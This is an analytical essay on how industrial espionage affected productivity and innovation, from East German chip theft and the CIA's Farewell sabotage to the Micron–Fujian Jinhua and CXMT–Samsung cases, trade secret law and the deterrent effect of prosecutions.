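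The 562% figure may be too high. The simulation assumes that each item helped electronics as much as other industries, but electronics received 5.3 items per million euros of output, compared with an average of 1.5, and many of them may have repeated information about the same computers. Electronics was also further behind than most sectors, and the results by starting gap suggest that such sectors gained less from each item.

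Glitz and Meyersson's estimates for industry as a whole grew as they revised their work. The 2017 working paper says that without espionage, the average productivity gap in 1989 would have been 6.3 percentage points larger on a logarithmic scale, or about 207% instead of 189% on the scale used for electronics. The final article, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), concludes that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without espionage.

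Two summaries of intermediate versions give other figures. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics (BSE), says the gap would have been 9.5% bigger, while ITIF (2020) reports that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower. The last column of the table puts all four figures on the same scale, assuming that BSE's figure refers to the ratio between the two countries' productivity.

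| Version | Effect as published | How much espionage raised East German productivity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 working paper | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage | 6.3% |
| Version summarised by BSE | Gap 9.5% bigger without espionage | 9.5% |
| Version summarised by ITIF | East German productivity 10.3% lower without espionage | 11.5% |
| 2020 article | East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower without espionage | 15.3% |

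The estimated effect of the information itself hardly changed. According to ITIF (2022), the 2020 article found that one standard deviation of information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 6.9 in 2017. So most of the increase in the overall estimate probably comes from how Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies. The same may be true of electronics, where ITIF's 2020 summary gives a gain of 41% instead of 28%.

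The financial return looks very large in every estimate. The 2017 paper puts the benefit at about €4.6 billion in 1988, and the American Economic Association gives roughly €10 billion a year for the 2020 article. The intelligence service's operating budget in the late 1980s was only about 31 million marks, in a mix of East and West German currency. But that budget excludes what East German industry had to spend to use the information. The country put about 14 billion marks into microelectronics.

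### Less research at home

East German companies applied for fewer patents after they received more stolen information. In the 2017 paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in this information reduced patent applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output over the next three years, around half the average. West German patenting did not change.

This suggests that espionage replaced some of East Germany's own research. But patents are an imperfect measure, because engineers who spend three years getting a copied chip to work may have done plenty of research without inventing anything they could patent. Copying can still leave a company with less experience of choosing its own direction, and it will need that experience if it catches up and has nobody left to copy.

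In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, the 1989 electronics gap would have been 603% without espionage if East Germany had done no extra research. It would have been 562% if extra research had made up for some of the missing information. On these figures, the reduction in research that came with espionage cancelled out about a fifth of the sector's gain from it.

Each invention that espionage displaced may have been a bigger loss than the simulation assumes. Hipp, Jindra and Medase (2024), in *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer*, point out that Glitz and Meyersson counted patent applications only from East Germany's industrial conglomerates and left out its research institutes. They argue that this omission understates how much East German inventions contributed to productivity. They also criticise the output data and the lack of direct figures for capital. Using different data, they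 found that new knowledge raised productivity in East Germany about as much as it did in West Germany.

### The U61000 memory chip

The best-known product of East Germany's chip programme was the U61000, a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the state company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, whose account Glitz and Meyersson quote, an informant code-named Zelter delivered information on making complex chips in May 1988 and a memory chip in June, and another source, Joker, obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip on 3 September.

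Nine days later, engineers presented the U61000 to Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader. Joker's material must have come too late to shape the chip they showed him, but it could have helped with production afterwards. The earlier deliveries may have been more useful.

East Germany almost caught up in developing a working one-megabit chip, but not in mass-producing it. In 1977, the ruling party's Central Committee had learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. When East Germany's one-megabit chip, the U61000, appeared, Japan's Toshiba had been mass-producing one for two years, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for Berlin's DDR Museum. A research centre in Dresden made the U61000 only in small quantities, and each chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Toshiba was already developing a four-megabit chip.

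East Germany had also struggled with the previous generation, despite having more help. In 1985 it secretly agreed to pay Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. Toshiba later feared being caught breaking export controls and asked the East Germans to destroy the designs. They destroyed copies in front of Toshiba's representatives and kept the originals. Even so, each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, at least ten times the price of similar chips in Western Europe. The East Germans had trouble building clean enough factories, and shortages kept interrupting production.

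Official figures may have hidden some of these problems. In 1985 East German officials negotiated to buy about 50,000 simpler memory chips from a South Korean company, which agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. One official admitted that the main purpose was to save face with the country's leaders. Official statistics would have overstated the East German electronics industry's productivity if they counted such chips as domestic output.

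### Why economists and historians disagree

Macrakis concluded that the Stasi's scientific espionage ultimately failed. She argued that its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East Germany spent more and more on stealing technology instead of developing it. Other historians add that agents often obtained technology that East German factories could not use. Glitz and Meyersson, however, consider the programme a success.

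East Germany's leaders wanted the country to become a world leader in computer technology, and by that standard the programme clearly failed. Glitz and Meyersson ask a partly different question, which is whether East German industry would have been less productive without espionage. If the productivity of East German electronics in 1989 is set at 100, West Germany's was 516, and East Germany's would have been about 78 without espionage. That gain is large, but East Germany would have needed more than five times its actual productivity to match West Germany.

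The two kinds of evidence also cover different things. Glitz and Meyersson's electronics sector includes office machines and computers as well as chips. Stolen information could have helped a computer factory even if the chip factories were failing, because assembling a computer from bought or smuggled chips is easier than making the chips. By 1973 the East German company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year, after engineers had taken apart Western machines such as the IBM 360.

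### Comparing the Soviet bloc with China

BSE gives several reasons why the East German results may not apply today, including the planned economy, the broad trade embargo against the communist bloc and changes in how spies work. But it suggests that countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia, may turn stolen information into productivity much as East Germany did.

China's chip companies have had important advantages over East Germany's. For years they could buy most foreign chipmaking machines and hire large numbers of foreign engineers. Many of their customers could also choose foreign chips, which gave the companies a reason to improve quality and cut costs. CXMT now makes DRAM in large volumes, while East Germany made only small quantities of the U61000. CXMT therefore learns from its own production in a way that Soviet and East German factories could not. There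 is also little sign that the theft made CXMT stop developing its own technology, since its research staff is growing fast.

The finding about sectors close to the frontier suggests that a new theft would help CXMT more than it would help China's EUV project, which still lacks good enough mirrors. Hackers can now take far more files than the Stasi's informants could carry, but most of the extra files may be worthless if, as before, only a small share is valuable. AI could make the valuable files easier to find.

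Export controls make China's position more like the Soviet Union's because they force its chipmakers to rely on domestic machines and materials. Chinese suppliers are much stronger than Soviet ones were, but the factory in Yerevan had complete instructions and new Japanese machines and apparently still failed for lack of good metal. A Chinese fab with a stolen recipe could have the same trouble if it lost access to Japanese light-sensitive coatings and domestic ones were not pure enough.

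## How theft can slow the thief or the victim

East German companies did less research of their own as more stolen information arrived. Theft can also slow the thief if the owner plants faulty material for it to steal, or if a government punishes it by cutting off its supply of machines. The victim may slow down if it loses the sales that pay for its research, or if protecting its secrets hinders its engineers.

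### Faulty chips for the KGB

In 1981 France told the United States that it had a source inside the KGB, an engineer named Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell. Vetrov's job was to assess the technology the KGB's scientific branch had stolen. He photographed about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 KGB officers and showed which technology the Soviet Union still wanted.

Gus Weiss, an economist on President Reagan's National Security Council, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that he met the CIA's director, William Casey, in January 1982 and proposed giving the KGB the products on that shopping list. The products would first be altered so that they seemed genuine on arrival and failed later. Casey liked the idea, and American companies helped to prepare the goods. According to Weiss, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas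 pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

The evidence for Vetrov's leak is strong. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and Weiss says Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources in all. This must have reduced the flow of stolen technology, whatever happened to the altered chips.

The evidence for the sabotage is much weaker. Weiss proposed the operation himself and wrote about it more than a decade later. He cites a magazine report, a 1995 book and a conversation with a head of NASA, but no CIA records. He does not say how many chips the CIA altered, which equipment they went into or what happened when they failed. He also says the Soviet Union never detected the programme, in which case the CIA would have needed other sources to find out how much damage it did.

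Thomas Reed, who had also worked on the National Security Council, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous pipeline explosion in Siberia in the summer of 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region denied it, and no Soviet document released so far confirms it. The explosion would also have come only about five months after Weiss met with Casey, leaving very little time to alter the software, get it to the KGB and have Soviet engineers install it.

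### What suspicion costs

Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviet Union would start to doubt everything its spies had collected. Engineers would then have to test stolen material before relying on it, or throw it away.

Suppose a genuine stolen file saves a company 12 months, and relying on a false one delays it by six months. Testing takes two months and always reveals a false file. The table gives the average number of months saved.

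| Chance that the file is false | Company trusts the file | Company tests it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 33% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | −2.4 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, testing the files is worthwhile only if more than a third of them are likely to be false. Even if half are false, a company that tests them saves four months on average. Suspicion reduces the value of stolen files, but the owner would have to plant a great many false ones to make them worthless.

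Some faults are harder to find than the example assumes. An engineer can check the setting for a single etching step on a few wafers, but a setting that makes chips wear out early might show up only in an ageing test. A standard ageing test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Faults that appear only in finished DRAM chips would each take two to three months to find. If a stolen recipe had six such faults, finding them one after another would take 12 to 18 months, which could cancel out much of the time saved by the theft.

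No chipmaker is publicly known to have fed false recipes to a rival, and one that did would risk its own engineers using the wrong version. Suspicion can also affect hardware that a company buys. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in its H20 accelerators. Nvidia denied the allegation, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from using the chips.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

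Exposure has done far more visible damage to one Chinese chipmaker, Fujian Jinhua, than sabotage has done to any. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, the state-owned company was founded in February 2016 solely to make DRAM. It had no manufacturing process of its own, so it paid the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop one. The contract gave UMC $300 million in equipment and $400 million for the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *UMC to Pay U.S. Justice Department $60 Million for Infringing Micron's IP*. Taiwan's government approved the deal.

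UMC made logic chips and had no advanced DRAM process either, but it had begun hiring people who knew such a process. Stephen Chen, the president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, resigned in July 2015 and went to UMC. J.T. Ho followed in November, according to Courthouse News, and Kenny Wang in April 2016. Erie (2025), in *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*, reports that Wang copied Micron's files to a USB drive and his Google Drive in his last two weeks there, and started at UMC two days after leaving. Prosecutors said he took more than 900 files. They accused the three men of taking material that included a 233-page document on making 25 nm DRAM, according to The Register (2018).

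UMC later admitted much of what happened next, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*. UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops disconnected from the company network, so that employees could keep using the material without IT noticing. Wang used one of Micron's files to adjust the design rules for the new memory. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Fujian Jinhua that month.

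Micron sued both companies in December 2017. They sued Micron in China for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a Chinese court temporarily banned sales of some Micron products, which Micron said made up about 1% of its revenue.

On 30 October 2018 the United States put Jinhua on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers needed a licence to sell Jinhua anything covered by American export rules, and officials would normally refuse one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018). The US Department of Commerce explained in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) that Jinhua would soon have substantial DRAM capacity, probably based on American technology, and could threaten the survival of companies that supplied the American military. Prosecutors made their indictment public two days later.

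Jinhua's $6 billion plant was then within months of full production, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report republished by Air Freight News. American and European suppliers pulled out their engineers, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua stopped making memory chips within a few months.

The courts took much longer. In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one charge of receiving and keeping a stolen trade secret and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. In return, prosecutors dropped the charge of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to UMC (2020). UMC settled with Micron a year later for an undisclosed sum.

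In June 2020 a Taiwanese court fined UMC NT$100 million and sentenced Ho, Wang and a third employee to prison terms of 4.5 to 6.5 years. In January 2022 an appeal court reduced the fine to NT$20 million (about $700,000), cut Ho's sentence to one year and Wang's to six months, and acquitted the third employee. The Supreme Court sent the individuals' cases back for another hearing, and they were still pending in September 2023.

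Jinhua denied the charges. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it after a non-jury trial, finding that prosecutors had not proved it misappropriated Micron's data, the South China Morning Post reported. Micron and Jinhua had agreed in December 2023 to drop all claims against each other. At the time, Micron was trying to repair relations with Beijing, which had barred its chips from critical infrastructure that May.

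### Stolen files or missing machines

The punishments bore little relation to what the courts found.

| Company | Findings about theft | Access to American machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMC | Pleaded guilty to one count | Kept it | $60 million American fine; still a major foundry |
| Fujian Jinhua | Acquitted | Lost it in October 2018 | Stopped making DRAM |
| CXMT | Former Samsung employees convicted; company not charged | Mostly kept it until October 2022 | 10% of global DRAM revenue in 2026 |

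Comparing Jinhua with CXMT suggests that losing the machines decided the outcome for Jinhua. Both companies started in 2016 with government money and, according to prosecutors, another company's recipe. CXMT could keep buying machines for four more years. It earned 77.6 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

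Jinhua might have struggled even with the machines. A plant months from full production can still be years from a good yield, and Jinhua had lost UMC's engineers as well as its suppliers. The Micron document in the indictment described a 25 nm process, while Samsung had been mass-producing 18 nm DRAM since 2016. If Jinhua's process was of a similar generation to Micron's, it would have started well behind the leaders. Jinhua had a reason to claim that success was close, and so did the Commerce Department, because that made the threat sound more serious.

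But the alleged theft was probably also why Jinhua lost the machines so early. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Jinhua, it cited the likely American origin of the company's technology, and it did not blacklist CXMT at the same time. Without the allegation, Jinhua could probably have bought equipment for several more years, though it would have needed longer to develop a process to run on it.

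Jinhua restarted in 2022 with Huawei's help and switched to logic chips. By February 2026, Chinese suppliers were using its production line to test new machines and materials, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

Reports disagree about whether Jinhua is making DRAM again. A post in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* says that Jinhua is mass-producing 19 nm DRAM and planned to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Citrini Research, as reported by Tom's Hardware, forecasts no DRAM capacity at Jinhua for 2026 and expects the first 60,000-wafer phase to receive its equipment only by the end of the year. In May 2026, Liu (2026) wrote that CXMT was still widely regarded as China's only mass producer of DRAM. The forum post gives no source that readers can check, so Citrini's account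 is more likely to be right.

If it is, Jinhua will start large-scale DRAM production in 2027 at the earliest, at least eight years later than it planned. That delay is longer than any plausible estimate of the time that Micron's files saved. Jinhua may now get CXMT's DRAM process legally, since the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its technology.

### What CXMT cost Samsung

When South Korean prosecutors announced the indictments in the CXMT case in December 2025, they estimated that the theft had cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.7 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. They expected the total damage to reach at least tens of trillions of won.

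The 2024 figure of 5 trillion won is hard to reconcile with CXMT's revenue that year, which was about 24.2 billion yuan, or roughly 4.6 trillion won. Samsung would have fallen short of the figure even if every CXMT customer had bought from it instead at the same price. Samsung had about 41% of the DRAM market, so if CXMT's customers had divided their orders among the remaining suppliers much as other buyers did, Samsung would have gained only about 1.9 trillion won.

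CXMT's chips also lowered prices, which reduced what Samsung earned from its own customers. Samsung sold about 54 trillion won of DRAM in 2024, so CXMT would have had to lower prices by more than 8% for that alone to account for the missing 5 trillion won. That is possible, because buyers still need nearly as much memory when prices rise. But the loss from lower prices can't simply be added to the loss of customers, because prices would have been about the same if Samsung and others had replaced all of CXMT's output.

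Both calculations also assume that CXMT would have sold nothing without Samsung's recipe. CXMT had other advantages and would probably have sold some memory by 2024 anyway. If the theft accounted for half of CXMT's sales and half the effect on prices, Samsung's loss would be between 1 trillion and 2.5 trillion won. The prosecutors' figure is better treated as an upper limit.

### From lost sales to research

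Lost sales slow the victim's progress only if they reduce its research. ITIF has argued that they do, because chipmakers pay for the next generation of technology with revenue from the current one.

Samsung spent 35 trillion won on research and development in 2024, about 11.6% of its sales. At that rate, another 5 trillion won in sales would have added 0.58 trillion won, or 1.7%, to its research budget. If a process takes five years to develop and spending 1.7% less makes it take 1.7% longer, losing those sales to theft would delay Samsung's next process by about one month. A loss of 1 trillion to 2.5 trillion won would delay it by one or two weeks.

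Even this is probably too high, because Samsung does not always cut research when its sales fall. In 2023 a memory slump caused its chip division to lose almost 15 trillion won, yet Samsung raised its research spending from 24.9 trillion won to 28.3 trillion, and raised it again in both 2024 and 2025. These figures cover the whole company, including phones and televisions, so Samsung could still have cut particular memory projects. Samsung did fall behind SK Hynix in high-bandwidth memory during this period, but SK Hynix went through the same slump and had less money.

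In 2026 memory makers have more money than they can quickly turn into research. Micron, the alleged victim in the Jinhua case, made a profit of $28.2 billion on revenue of $41.5 billion in the three months to 28 May (Yicai, *Micron's Strong Results Send Chinese Memory Chip Stocks to Record Highs*, 2026). At that rate, 12 days of profit would equal Samsung's alleged loss for 2024. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 58% to 63% in the second quarter (Jiemian, *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*) and by a further 13% to 18% in the third (China Daily, *Chinese memory chip stocks surge*, 2026). Together these forecasts imply a rise of 79% to 92% in six months.

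During a shortage, Samsung can sell everything it makes, so CXMT takes few of its customers. CXMT still reduces Samsung's profits by keeping prices lower than they would otherwise be. That loss may be larger in won than in 2024, but even if Samsung had the money, it would struggle to spend much of it on faster research, because experienced engineers and time on test lines are also scarce.

The harm could be greater when prices fall. Memory makers often build too many factories during a boom, and CXMT's factories will still be there when the boom ends. Citrini's model predicts that CXMT will grow from about 350,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 950,000 by 2030. It also predicts that the world's memory supply will still fall 28.7 exabytes short of demand in 2030, when demand will be 157.5 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). If demand from AI grows more slowly than the model predicts,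 the companies with the highest costs will have to cut their spending first.

Studies have found conflicting effects of ordinary Chinese competition on innovation. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that European companies facing more Chinese imports patented more and adopted more technology. Autor and colleagues (2020) found that American manufacturers facing more Chinese competition patented less and spent less on research. Neither study isolated competition based on stolen technology. A leader such as Samsung may work harder when a rival gets closer, while a weaker company may give up.

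Small companies are more vulnerable. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel paid an engineer to steal control software from its supplier, American Superconductor. Sinovel was also American Superconductor's largest customer, and it stopped accepting and paying for deliveries. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Few large chipmakers depend so heavily on one customer, but a start-up that makes a single machine or chip might.

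### The cost of keeping secrets

A company can protect its secrets by letting fewer employees see them, but chipmaking problems often cross departments. If a hole is too narrow to fill with metal, the engineer who deposits the metal may need data from the etching step. Waiting for permission to see the data delays the answer, and an engineer who does not know the data exist will not ask for them.

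In the model of falling defects, a factory with a learning time of 12 months needs 27.6 months to cut defects from 1.0 to 0.1 per square centimetre. If restrictions on data raise the learning time to 13 months, it needs 29.9 months. The extra 2.3 months is longer than the delay from even the largest estimate of Samsung's lost sales, so the restrictions would slow the victim more than the theft did. They may still be worthwhile if they keep a rival years further behind.

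Restrictions on software can also slow a company down. In May 2023 Samsung barred employees from using outside AI chatbots on company devices, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. AI tools have since become much more useful to engineers, so a ban like this would slow a company more in 2026. The company can limit the slowdown by running a model on its own servers, although the best models are usually available only from outside providers.

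The American government also imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. Daniel Gross (2023) studied these applications in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The secrecy seems to have kept the inventions out of public view, but it also made them harder to sell and led to fewer later inventions that built on them. The affected companies moved their patenting to other fields.

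Legal protection can encourage research as well as slow it. Ivan Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that stronger state trade secret laws in the United States were associated with higher research spending by large companies and those in high-technology industries. Companies may invest more when they expect to keep their findings secret.

Laws that stop people from changing jobs have a worse record. Some American states let courts block an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably reveal secrets. Similar reasoning kept Liang Mong-song away from Samsung. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, found that inventors' patenting suffered in states that adopted the rule. They did not find that fewer job moves explained the change. Their results better fit the explanation that inventors had less reason to impress other employers.

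Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that afterwards, inventors there changed jobs about 8% less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was strongest for inventors with narrow specialities, like many engineers in chip factories.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, examined every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Listed companies invested more when enforcement became stricter, but produced fewer inventions. Apparently, they lost more by learning less from other companies than they gained by keeping their own knowledge.

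Patents are a poor measure of progress in chipmaking because companies keep many process improvements secret, and stricter laws might lead them to patent less and hide more. But Irwin and Klenow's finding that DRAM makers learned from one another also suggests that tighter secrecy can slow progress. They estimated that a company learns 30% as much from other companies' production as from its own. If a company makes a tenth of the world's DRAM and its own production counts as one unit of experience, the other nine units add 2.7, for a total of 3.7. If tighter secrecy across the industry halved what companies learned from one another, the total would fall to 2.35. At the learning rate Irwin and Klenow estimated, the company's costs would be about 16% higher.

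### Whether prosecutions deter theft

There is little direct evidence on whether prosecutions deter theft, because nobody can count the thefts that did not happen. The closest evidence from chipmaking concerns patents. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, studied the American semiconductor industry from 1973 to 2003. When an inventor left a company known for suing over patents, the new employer built less on the old employer's inventions. The effect was strongest when the new employer was a start-up. A reputation for suing may also have discouraged companies from using knowledge that was legal to use.

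Individual cases give less reason to think that punishment deters theft. TSMC sued SMIC again the year after their first settlement, alleging that the copying had continued. Prosecutors say that CXMT's employees obtained SK Hynix's process in June 2020, more than a year and a half after the United States blacklisted and indicted Jinhua. The Jinhua case did seem to change CXMT's behaviour. In 2019 Nikkei reported that CXMT had reworked its designs to use less American technology, and the company publicised its lawful purchase of Qimonda's files. CXMT may have been trying to avoid punishment without giving up stolen knowledge.

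Fines are often small compared with what a company can gain. UMC's American and Taiwanese fines came to about 15% of the $400 million that Jinhua had agreed to pay for the technology. If UMC had expected a one in three chance of getting caught, the expected fine would have been about 5% of that sum. UMC also paid a settlement to Micron and its own legal fees, and it lost the rest of the project, but it could not have known in 2016 how much it would have to pay.

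Prosecutions can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. The American government's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, brought cases against academics as well as companies. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American university researchers of Chinese origin and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Some who leave may go to work for the companies that the prosecutions were supposed to hold back.

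Cutting off machines is a much stronger threat than a fine, as Jinhua's case shows. But it works best against a company that still has something to lose. SMIC and Huawei are already on the Entity List, so the United States can take less from them if it catches them stealing. The threat will weaken further if Chinese companies learn to make the machines themselves, and Jinhua's production line now helps them test the ones they build.
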